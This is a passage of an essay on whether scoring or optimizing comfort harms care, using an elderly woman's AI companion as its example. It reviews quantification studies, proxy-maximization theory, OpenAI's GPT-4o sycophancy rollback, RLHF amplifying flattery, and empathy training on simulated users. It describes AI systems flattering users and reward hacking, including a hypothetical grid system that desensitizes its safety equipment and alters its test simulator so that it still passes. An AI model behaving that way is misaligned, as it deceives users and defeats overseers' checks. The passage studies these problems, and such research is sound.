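Rewards can put people off things they used to like. In a 1973 experiment, children who had been offered a reward for colouring did less of it later, when there was no reward. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Jordan Etkin tested whether counting an activity could have the same effect without a reward.

In the first of six experiments, 105 students were paid a fixed amount to colour simple shapes for ten minutes. Half of them saw a running count of the shapes they had finished. These students finished more shapes but enjoyed colouring less, and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative. The other experiments used walking and reading.

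| Activity | Participants | Output without and with a visible count | Enjoyment (1 to 7) without and with a visible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, 10 minutes | 105 students | 6.9 and 8.7 shapes | 5.1 and 4.6 |
| Walking, one day | 95 students | More steps with the count | 5.3 and 4.8 |
| Walking, one day | 100 students | More steps with the count | 5.2 and 4.5 |
| Reading, 8 minutes | 310 students | 13.4 and 16.1 pages | 6.0 and 5.2 |
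| Reading, 8 minutes | 236 adults online | 10.6 and 12.6 pages | 5.6 and 5.3 |
| Reading, 8 minutes | 66 students | 14.4 and 16.7 pages | 5.4 and 4.7 |

Etkin argues that people who do something for fun don't usually think about how much they have done, and that a count draws their attention to quantity, which they associate with work. Students who could read their pedometers rated walking as more like work, and they felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day. When Etkin told readers beforehand that reading is useful and educational, the page count no longer reduced their enjoyment. Distraction doesn't seem to be the cause. Etkin repeated the colouring experiment, this time showing the comparison group a random letter instead of a count, and the students who saw the count still enjoyed colouring less.

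The effect could continue after the count was gone. In the fifth experiment, Etkin removed the page count after eight minutes and let everyone read for two more. People who had seen the count read 3.75 more pages, compared with 4.20 for people who hadn't. In the sixth, 48.5 percent of the students without a count chose to keep reading, compared with 27.3 percent of those who could check one. That experiment had only 66 students, so the difference was about seven people.

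In the first walking experiment, students who accepted a pedometer enjoyed walking less than the comparison group, even though they had chosen to be counted. All but four of the students who were offered one accepted it. In a separate survey, 88 percent of people wanted a count of their steps, and on average they expected it to make walking more enjoyable. So Edith and Joan both wanting the app would be weak evidence that it won't spoil their calls.

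The losses of enjoyment are modest, between about 0.4 and 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, and two of the six narrowly miss statistical significance. The walking results look a little too strong. When the logarithms Etkin analysed are converted back to steps, a typical student in the first walking experiment took about 1,100 steps with a sealed pedometer and 2,900 with a readable one. It would be surprising if seeing a step count more than doubled how far people walk. Perhaps students with sealed pedometers wore them less carefully, although nearly all said they had kept them on all day.

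A more important limit on what the experiments can tell us about a ban on measuring is that Etkin measured everybody. The sealed pedometers still counted steps, and Etkin recorded how many pages the comparison groups read. The experiments therefore compare people who could see a number with people who couldn't. They give Edith and Joan a reason to hide their scores, but no reason to think that a hidden score would hurt them.

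### When tracking helps

Etkin's tasks were easy, so people could learn little from a count about how good they were at them. In *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, Jin, Halvari and colleagues used harder ones. They gave 226 American adults maths problems for seven minutes and showed half of them a running tally of attempts and correct answers. Women who saw the tally enjoyed the problems more than women who didn't (5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.2). Men who saw it enjoyed them somewhat less (4.3 compared with 4.8), though this difference could be due to chance.

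Jin and colleagues think the tally reassured women who had underestimated themselves. The women expected to solve fewer problems than the men did, but they performed equally well. In a later experiment with word puzzles, the researchers told some participants that they had beaten 90 percent of other people in a practice round. Among women who had received this encouragement, the tally no longer raised enjoyment. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence from this later experiment is weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the key result would not be statistically significant by the usual standard in a two-tailed test.

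Stiglbauer, Weber and Batinic (2019), in *Does your health really benefit from using a self-tracking device?*, ran a longer trial with 80 students in Austria. Half wore an activity tracker for two weeks while the other half waited their turn. Compared with the waiting students, the wearers reported small gains in physical health and sense of accomplishment. Both groups became much more conscious of their health, perhaps because the researchers had asked them about it. This matters for studies of measurement because a questionnaire is also a measurement and can change the people who fill it in.

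People also expect numbers to motivate them. Pettinico and Milne's *Living by the numbers* (2017) found this in two online experiments with 331 people, one about fitness and one about reducing carbon footprints, though the effect didn't hold for people over 50. But Etkin's walkers show that people can be wrong about how a count will affect them.

The larger literature is just as mixed. In *Self-quantification and consumer well-being*, Jain, Pradhan and colleagues combined 31 results from more than 14,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.15 between self-tracking and wellbeing, which means that tracking accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in wellbeing between people. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. People who tracked themselves also tended to worry more about their bodies, and this worry was associated with lower self-esteem and wellbeing.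 Since much of this research consists of surveys, it's often unclear whether tracking affects how people feel or whether people who feel a certain way are more likely to track.

Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin paid people to do brief, dull tasks, and that nobody can learn much about lasting enjoyment from ten minutes of colouring. Payment can't explain Etkin's results, because Etkin paid the comparison groups too, but the point about dull tasks is fair. Flora and Brown instead surveyed 34 keen cyclists, most of whom had exercised for decades. Nearly all used a bike computer, and on average they said it made cycling more enjoyable. The sample was almost bound to produce this result, because cyclists who hated the numbers would have taken the computer off, and those who had given up cycling because of them wouldn't have been at the training camp or triathlon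 club dinner where the researchers handed out the survey.

These findings could be reconciled if counting tends to spoil things people do for their own sake and tends to help when they have a goal or doubt their ability. Etkin found some evidence for this in an additional study, in which 300 people read with or without a page count and half had the goal of reading as many pages as possible. The count reduced enjoyment for people without the goal and seemed to increase it for people with the goal, though the increase could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, counting could spoil Joan's calls, because she doesn't ring Edith to achieve anything. The same may not be true of Edith's carer, for whom care is already work. But none of these experiments scored a conversation or a relationship, so applying their results to either is a guess.

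### Choosing when only some things have numbers

A count can also affect someone who isn't doing the activity, such as a manager choosing between two carers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Linda Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on such choices, 8 in the main paper with 9,303 participants and 13 in a supplement with 13,936. The researchers preregistered all of them, committing to a plan before collecting the data. In the basic design, people choose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly choose which respect to describe with numbers, and describe the other with words, symbols or bars.

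In one experiment, 2,000 people decided which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance in the company, and the other was more likely to stay. For both engineers, participants saw either the chances of advancing or the chances of staying as percentages, and the other as phrases such as "highly likely". A key gave the percentage for every phrase, so all participants had the same information. When the chances of advancing were shown as percentages, 44.2 percent of participants promoted the engineer more likely to advance, compared with 21.8 percent when the chances of staying were shown as percentages.

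Chang and colleagues also found that numbers distorted the choice only when one attribute was described in numbers and the other in words. When both were in numbers, 27.9 percent of people promoted the engineer more likely to advance, and when both were in words, 32.7 percent did, a difference small enough to be chance.

Chang and colleagues' main explanation is that numbers are easier to compare. To test it, they asked people to choose between two park plans, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. They wrote some scores as easy fractions, such as 75/100, and others as awkward fractions of the same value, such as 51/68. With easy fractions, 84.1 percent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was scored numerically, compared with 75.0 percent when efficiency was. With awkward fractions, the advantage of the numerical score disappeared. In another experiment,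 numerical scores had a stronger effect on people who felt comfortable with numbers, but mathematical skill made no clear difference. The researchers found no sign that people thought something was more important because it had a number.

The effect can cost people money. In a hiring game, participants earned a bonus based on how well their chosen worker did in a quiz, and could see each worker's scores in two other games. They earned 6 percent less when only the less informative score was shown as a number. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives an example with much higher stakes, treatment for terminal cancer, where life expectancy is easier to count than quality of life.

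This is good evidence that Edith's agency could undervalue the carer who sat with her, even if its managers care about comfort as much as completed tasks. But it doesn't show whether they should measure more or less. They could put a number on comfort too, or describe both time and comfort in words. Either would have worked in the promotion experiment, because every phrase had an exact numerical equivalent. Edith's conversation about her sister has no such equivalent, so a comfort score might correct one distortion but introduce another. The same effect occurs when people choose hotels, so it gives no reason to protect care in particular.

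In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin combined surveys, experiments and data on app downloads, with 8,101 participants in all. They found that people are less keen to quantify behaviour that they consider private, unimportant or outside their control, or that they want to do less of. In a test with imaginary apps, describing a behaviour as private reduced interest in tracking it by about as much as adding 92 cents to the price. Each of the other three beliefs had about the same effect as adding three or four dollars.

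The people Pan and colleagues studied were more interested in counting behaviour they thought important, which doesn't fit the idea that people instinctively keep numbers away from whatever they value most. The findings fit a concern about privacy better. But the study asked people about tracking themselves, and someone who would happily count their own steps might still object to an employer or a care agency doing it.

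### Fines, compensation and blood

The evidence that prices change motives is older and better known, and critics of markets, including Sandel, rely on it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high when the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

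The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt: parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and may have inferred from the fine that it would be nothing very serious. Either could explain why the effect outlasted the fine. The experiment involved only ten centres and one small fine, so it doesn't show that a fine of 200 shekels would have failed.

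Staff at the four comparison centres, which had no fine, also recorded who was late, and lateness didn't rise there. As with Etkin's sealed pedometers, a count that people never saw had no apparent effect on them.

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), surveyed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for storing nuclear waste. Initially, 50.8 percent said they would accept the site. The researchers then asked them to suppose that the Swiss parliament had offered each resident between about $2,000 and $6,500 a year in compensation. Support fell to 24.6 percent, and raising the offer persuaded almost nobody.

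One explanation is that people had been willing to do their civic duty but weren't willing to take a bribe. Another is that a generous offer made the site seem dangerous, although few respondents said so when asked. The payment in the survey was hypothetical, and the same people answered both questions in turn, so they may have wanted to show the interviewer that money couldn't sway them. Their answers may also differ from how they would vote.

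Blood donation is the most thoroughly studied case. Titmuss based his claim that payment drives out donors mainly on a comparison of Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many were paid, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested the claim directly in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) by inviting students in Gothenburg to take the health examination that new donors need. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent agreed when offered about $7, and 53 percent agreed when they could give the money to charity instead. Payment made no clear difference among men.

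Field studies with existing blood services have produced mixed results. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also ran a field experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards attracted more still, without increasing the share of people the Red Cross had to turn away. But many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered no reward. A 2013 review by Claudia Niza, Burcu Tung and Theresa Marteau pooled a small number of studies and found no clear effect of financial incentives.

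These results may be compatible. Most people at a Red Cross drive have given blood before, and a gift card may give them a reason to come this week. The women in Gothenburg were deciding whether to become donors, and some may not have wanted to look as if they were doing it for $7. If so, Titmuss was right that some payments deter some people, but wrong that payment generally reduces the supply.

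Researchers once reported that people led to think of their time in terms of an hourly wage enjoyed a piece of music less, but two larger, preregistered replications didn't find the effect. Etkin's result is similar, so a large, preregistered replication of the walking and reading experiments would be more useful than another small study of a new activity.

### How to test training on a score

Visible counts and prices can change people's motives and what they pay attention to, but the size and direction of the change depend on the setting. This evidence is enough to reject the view that counting is always harmless, but it doesn't identify a class of goods that counting always damages, because the same kind of count can discourage one person and encourage another.

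These studies also don't test what happens when engineers train an AI system to raise a score. Etkin's participants responded to a number they could see, and Chang's used one to make a choice. Edith may never see the comfort score her voice companion is trained on, in which case it can't make her conversations feel like work. But the training changes the companion, which, unlike a pedometer that only counts steps, learns to say whatever raises the score.

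A study could separate these effects by randomly giving several hundred people who live alone one of four versions of the same companion for six months. For the first group, the supplier would compute no comfort score. For the second, it would compute and store the score, but nobody would look at it. The third group would see their own scores. For the fourth, the supplier would hide the score but train the companion to increase it. Comparing the first two groups would test whether measuring is harmful by itself, and comparing the second and fourth would test the effect of optimizing. The third group would show whether Etkin's findings about steps and pages also apply to conversation.

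The researchers would need to judge the results by something other than the comfort score. They could find out how often people saw their friends, whether they had told anyone about bad news, and whether relatives thought they were doing better or worse. Since Stiglbauer's students became more health-conscious without wearing a tracker, the researchers should also leave some participants alone until the final interview. They could train several copies of the fourth companion for different lengths of time to see whether any harm grew with training.

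If the first two groups did equally well and the fourth did worse, that would be a reason to ban optimizing the score but allow measuring it.

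## What happens to unmeasured values when a proxy is maximized

Even without such a trial, there are theoretical reasons to expect a companion trained to raise its comfort score to do worse than one whose score nobody uses. The length of a conversation and Edith's patience are both limited, so if training pushes the companion to use them on whatever raises the score, less remains for everything the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this tradeoff mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Neth accepts their central theorem but disputes their account of when its result is harmful.

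### The model

The model represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. In Edith's case, the features might be how comforted she feels, how honest the companion is with her, and how often it encourages her to ring her friends. True utility is another number, for how good the whole situation is. It rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.

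Resources are limited, so the companion can't keep raising every feature at once. The model represents this with a cost, which also rises with every feature and may not exceed a fixed limit. Each feature has a lower bound. The designers give the system a proxy that counts only some of the features. The system then changes the world step by step, within the cost limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

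Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose the proxy counts only comfort, and the companion has settled into conversations that are still somewhat honest. Being slightly less honest would free some time for the companion to be slightly more comforting. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy wasn't yet at its maximum. The same argument works for any omitted feature, however much people value it.

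The proof assumes that every feature uses up resources that another feature could use. If being honest with Edith also made her feel more comforted, training on comfort might preserve the honesty.

Even when features compete, driving one to its minimum isn't always a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result "may not even be suboptimal". In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Maximizing the proxy reduces x to zero and raises y to 5. That is also the best possible state, because each unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the limit of 5.

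### A worked example

Neth's main example shows how the same process can do harm. The features are happiness (x) and beauty (y), and neither can fall below zero. True utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before.

True utility is highest when half of the 20 goes to each feature. Each is then about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. Now suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy counts only happiness. The proxy is highest when beauty is zero, which leaves 19 for happiness and raises it to about 4.25. True utility is then also about 4.25.

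Neth considers what happens to a world that starts with 3 of each feature. The table shows one route it could take.

| Step | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend what is left of the 20 on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Give up one unit of beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Give up another | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Give up the last | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of beauty raises happiness by 0.42 units, and giving up the last raises it by only 0.08. A system that maximizes happiness gives up both, because it accepts any loss of beauty that increases happiness. Someone who saw only the first step would conclude that the proxy was working well.

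A world that starts with 2 of each feature has a true utility of 4, so it ends up slightly better off at 4.25. The two cases differ only in their starting point. The effect of Edith's companion could also depend on where she starts. Even a companion trained purely for comfort might improve her life if she talks to nobody else, but it might make her life worse if it gradually replaced the long, frank phone calls she already has with Joan.

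The example also gives a reason to measure more. Maximizing happiness alone leads to a state 2.39 units below the best one. Neth points out that finding out what matters and maximizing it would be better than using the proxy if doing so used up fewer than 2.39 units.

### When the result is harmful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a general condition for harm called compactness. Roughly, it holds if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. They prove that if and only if this condition holds, maximizing any incomplete proxy will push true utility below any level you choose, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

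"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community, but they include only two of these in the proxy. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain the harm, because the harm depends largely on how low the omitted features can fall. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty can't go below zero. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any measure of utility that has a worst possible value. If we convert true utility in the example to a scale from 0 to 1, keeping every state in the same order, compactness fails,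 but maximizing happiness still leads to the same state without any beauty.

Neth suggests two simpler conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present.

Maximizing the proxy can't lead to a best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually makes things worse than they are now if Actual Balance holds. Both conditions hold for the world that starts at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

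Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. The theorem takes the omitted features to their minimum, and Actual Balance is the claim that this would be worse than the present. But it identifies what someone who wants to restrict a reward has to show. For Edith's companion, they would have to show that a companion as comforting and as dishonest as possible would leave her worse off than she is today. Most people would probably agree that it would. For the software that plans the carers' routes, it would be much harder to find an omitted feature that matters as much.

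A further limitation, which Neth acknowledges, is that the theorem describes where the process ends but not how quickly it gets there. The supplier therefore can't use it to judge whether a week of training is safe.

### Why counting every feature may not be enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) shows that adding the missing features to a proxy can still fail if the proxy gives the features the wrong relative importance. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant kitchen and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The system's proxy rises with both, but it could still be highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

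Suppose the proxy in the happiness and beauty example counts both features but gives happiness nine times the weight of beauty. The proxy is then highest when happiness is 4.17 and beauty is 1, for a true utility of 5.17. That is better than leaving beauty out of the proxy, but worse than staying at the starting point of (3, 3).

Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that is right almost everywhere. Two trains approach a junction where an AI system controls two switches with four possible combined settings. The proxy values three of them correctly but gives its highest value to the setting that makes the trains crash. A test that checked settings at random would usually find nothing wrong, but a system that maximized the proxy would choose the crash. These results show that disastrous proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues note, not how often training would produce one.

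A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that earns a large reward for reaching its goal, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn that reward again. If its designers also give an intermediate stage one twentieth of the reward, the system can earn more on average by staying there forever. By the same logic, a companion that earned a little reward for each chat about ringing Joan might earn more by prolonging those chats than by getting Edith to make the call.

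### Why employers sometimes pay a fixed wage

Economists had already studied this problem in people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, since both must put what they want into terms that a person or machine can act on. Contracts usually leave things out, and economists have worked out what employers should do about these gaps.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests didn't cover. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

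Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right to prefer a fixed wage, even when the available measures are good and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In one of their examples, a contractor renovates a house, and the owner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into these. With a bonus for speed, every hour spent on details costs the contractor money, so the contractor spends no time on them. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favour speed or detail and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks, so the owner does best to offer no bonus.

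This result assumes that the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and that time spent on one task makes the other harder. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger.

The result depends on what an employer can check, not on the kind of work. Contracts for commercial buildings often include incentives to finish on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom say this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better than homeowners can.

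Edith's carer fits the model well. The carer presumably has some concern for Edith, so a flat wage leaves them free to sit with her when she cries. The companion fits less well because it has no wage. The nearest equivalent to a flat wage would be to leave comfort out of its reward and keep it close to its starting version. Whether that would be good for Edith depends on how the starting version behaves.

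Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives in the first. The agency could do this with software by optimizing a system that reminds Edith to take her pills, while keeping the system that talks to her about her sister separate and free of targets.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy.

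OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thought these ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

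OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

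This was a real case of a proxy rising while something it left out got worse. The case is less clear evidence for the theorem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. The ratings were also only part of the reward, so the case resembles the kitchen example in that adding another measure can do harm if it gets too much weight.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on people's preferences can increase flattery. In an idealized version of this training, the procedure multiplies each reply's initial probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the optimization. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

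Suppose that 20 percent of the companion's replies are flattering and earn a reward of 1.8, and the rest are frank and earn 1.1. The share of flattering replies rises to 33 percent when β is 1, 89 percent when β is 5, and more than 99 percent when β is 10. Stronger optimization produces almost constant flattery even though the raters' preference for it is still slight.

If frank replies earned the higher reward, the same procedure would reduce flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that training then changed behaviour in the expected direction in every setting they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. To do this, engineers must measure how often the system agrees with users, which a broad ban on measuring conversations might prevent.

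In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already seen the general pattern in language models. As they optimized the models against a learned reward, the quality of the replies first rose and then fell. Those models are now old, but the usual explanation doesn't depend on their age. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that a high reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimization leads to replies unlike those the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores for such replies can depend mostly on superficial features.

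### Stopping in time

If a proxy helps at first and harms later, engineers could try to stop optimizing it at the right moment. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical argument for limiting optimization. They show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But if the designers limit how far the system optimizes, even a goal with little information can produce better results than acting at random. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Their main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help you predict how good any other is. This is rarely true, though they partly relax the assumption.

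The right amount of optimization also depends on the proxy's errors. Some replies score very high because they are very good, and others because the reward model badly overrated them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that if extreme quality is more common than extreme error, selecting for higher scores keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, stronger optimization first becomes useless and then does harm.

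Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the system from changing any omitted feature, or regularly updating the proxy to count whatever matters most at the time. In their model, people who do both eventually reach the best state. Neth objects that this requires them to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

Neth's own, more modest advice is to build the best proxy possible, optimize it, stop if things start to get worse, and try to build a better one. This requires only a general sense of whether things are improving. OpenAI's expert testers had such a sense, but the company went by its measurements instead. It has since promised to block a release over qualitative concerns, even when the numbers look good.

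This advice is harder to follow when the damage is slow. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because flattery was visible in single conversations. If Edith rang Joan a little less often each month, it might be a year before anyone noticed, and then her daughter might blame age or the weather. Neth recognizes that effects can be delayed and that people may not be able to tell whether the optimization caused them. A supplier may also be unwilling to stop while its subscriptions are rising.

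### What the model supports

The model assumes that there is a right way to trade features against each other, and people who think some values are incommensurable will doubt this. Neth's conditions assume less. Actual Balance requires only that some states are better than others, and the ranking can have gaps. Someone who refuses to say how much comfort honesty is worth can still say that a companion with no honesty would be worse than the present one. So the warning about proxies doesn't depend on settling the dispute about incommensurability.

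But the model, like Goodhart's law, applies to other goods as much as to love and care. In research, a department that counts publications may flood journals with versions of the same paper. The most dangerous example in this literature comes from Marklund and colleagues, who imagine an AI system that manages the software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen when safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the system makes the equipment less sensitive. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

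The model therefore supports caution when a proxy omits something important, the omitted feature competes with what the proxy counts, the optimization is strong, and people would be slow to notice the harm. A comfort score for Edith's companion may well meet all four conditions. If so, there is a case for forbidding the supplier to maximize it, though that case would weaken if better tests could detect the harm early. The model wouldn't justify a ban on measuring comfort, because a score that nobody acts on doesn't divert resources from anything else.

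A ban on maximizing comfort could backfire in the same way as a ban on scoring it if the supplier trained the companion on minutes of use instead. The theorem would then apply to comfort as well as honesty. To protect Edith, the law would also have to limit how strongly the supplier optimizes whatever replaces the comfort score.

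## Care: scoring comfort and empathy

The danger of maximizing a comfort score depends on what the score leaves out. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that took shape in the 1980s, is an attempt to describe what good care includes. It emphasizes people's motives for caring, their emotions, and reasoning from particular cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*.

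### What care involves besides its results

*Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) divides care into four phases, a scheme Tronto developed with Berenice Fisher. Someone notices a need, takes responsibility for meeting it, does the work, and learns from the response whether the need was met. When Edith cried about her sister, her carer went through all four. The agency's app mainly records the third phase, as minutes and tasks, and the row of faces gives a little information about the fourth. The app has no record that the carer noticed Edith needed company more than clean sheets.

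The list of six tasks also assumes that the agency already knows what Edith needs. Tronto treats that assumption as a warning sign of bad care, because people's needs change, and carers, clients and experts disagree about them. In one of her examples, a frail woman refuses to move into assisted living because the homes near her don't allow pets, and she would be miserable without her dog. A home could score well on safety, food and cleanliness and still be wrong for her. A score could include whether she can keep her dog, but only if someone had first paid enough attention to her to ask what she needed.

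Care is also supposed to be for the sake of the person who receives it. Tronto (2008) notes in *Defining Care* that the philosopher Nel Noddings limits care to what is non-instrumental. On that definition, a carer who comforted Edith only to earn a bonus would not be caring for her. Edith might give that carer and a devoted one the same rating, and a better scale wouldn't distinguish them if they behaved identically.

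Noddings also thinks care is incomplete until the other person recognizes it. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, sets out the two conditions: one person cares for another, and the other recognizes this. If Noddings is right, feeling cared for is part of care, and Edith's rating measures something more important than its critics think. But the rating covers only the second condition. Training a companion to raise the rating would make people feel cared for whether or not anything cared for them.

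Bennett rejects the requirement that the recipient recognize the care, and argues that care comes in degrees. This seems more plausible. Noddings herself mentions people too paranoid to see that anyone cares for them, and it would be odd to say that a nurse who looks after such a person well has not cared for them at all. On Bennett's view, a rating can understate or overstate the quality of care.

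Tronto's more practical complaint is that satisfaction scores treat patients as well-informed customers who are able to choose, which many people who need care are not. Some nursing surveys accept answers only from the patient, although a daughter who visits every day may have noticed more. Tronto would rather have home-care workers meet in paid time to compare notes and discuss problems, and have some say in how managers supervise them. She supports this with argument rather than evidence from a trial. But she can't object to all assessment, because finding out whether care has worked is the fourth phase of care in her account.

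### Training a model on a simulated person's feelings

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent have trained a language model directly on a score for how someone feels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used simulated people, because training requires thousands of conversations. The method works as follows:

1. A second language model, the simulator, plays a character with a personality, a background story and a hidden wish, such as wanting useful advice or wanting someone to listen.
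2. The character describes a problem, and the model in training replies.
3. The simulator considers what the reply meant, whether it suited the hidden wish and how the character would feel. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by as much as 10 points.
4. The simulator writes the character's next message in a mood that fits the new score.
5. The conversation continues up to a fixed number of turns, but ends early if the character is fully satisfied or gives up. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for training the model.

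For example, if a character starts at 50 and three replies change the score by +8, −3 and +7, the reward is 0.62.

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in several ways. The table shows the results for the most successful version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. A conversation counts as failed if the final score is below 10.

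| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, average score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support, failed conversations | 76% | 9% |
| Ordinary chat, average score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary chat, failed conversations | 58% | 30% |

The model's score on a set of maths problems fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. The model began using praise and deeper forms of empathy much more often, but still rarely gave advice.

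These gains are large, but by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the characters in both training and testing. Although the test scenarios were new, part of the improvement could have come from learning which responses DeepSeek-V3 tends to score highly. When Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on a more reserved and demanding version of the simulator, it scored 59.6. The model may have adapted to the first version, or the second may have been harder to score well on.

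Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator works out each change in the score in set steps that a person can read. This makes the score easier to inspect than an ordinary reward model's. But a proof checker tests a fact about the proof, while the simulator only gives another model's opinion of how an imaginary person would feel. Wang and colleagues report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That is a good reason to use the scores to compare models, but Goodhart's law is a reason to trust them less once they become a reward.

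### What the simulated users wanted

The hidden wishes affect what the model learns. Of the 500 training characters, 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and 57 wanted praise for what they had done. Together they make up 24.6 percent of the characters, which is the share of validation-seeking users that *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives for Wang and colleagues' training set.

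Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of training with different shares of these characters, from none to half. They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Other language models counted the replies that told the poster they weren't in the wrong and didn't mention any fault.

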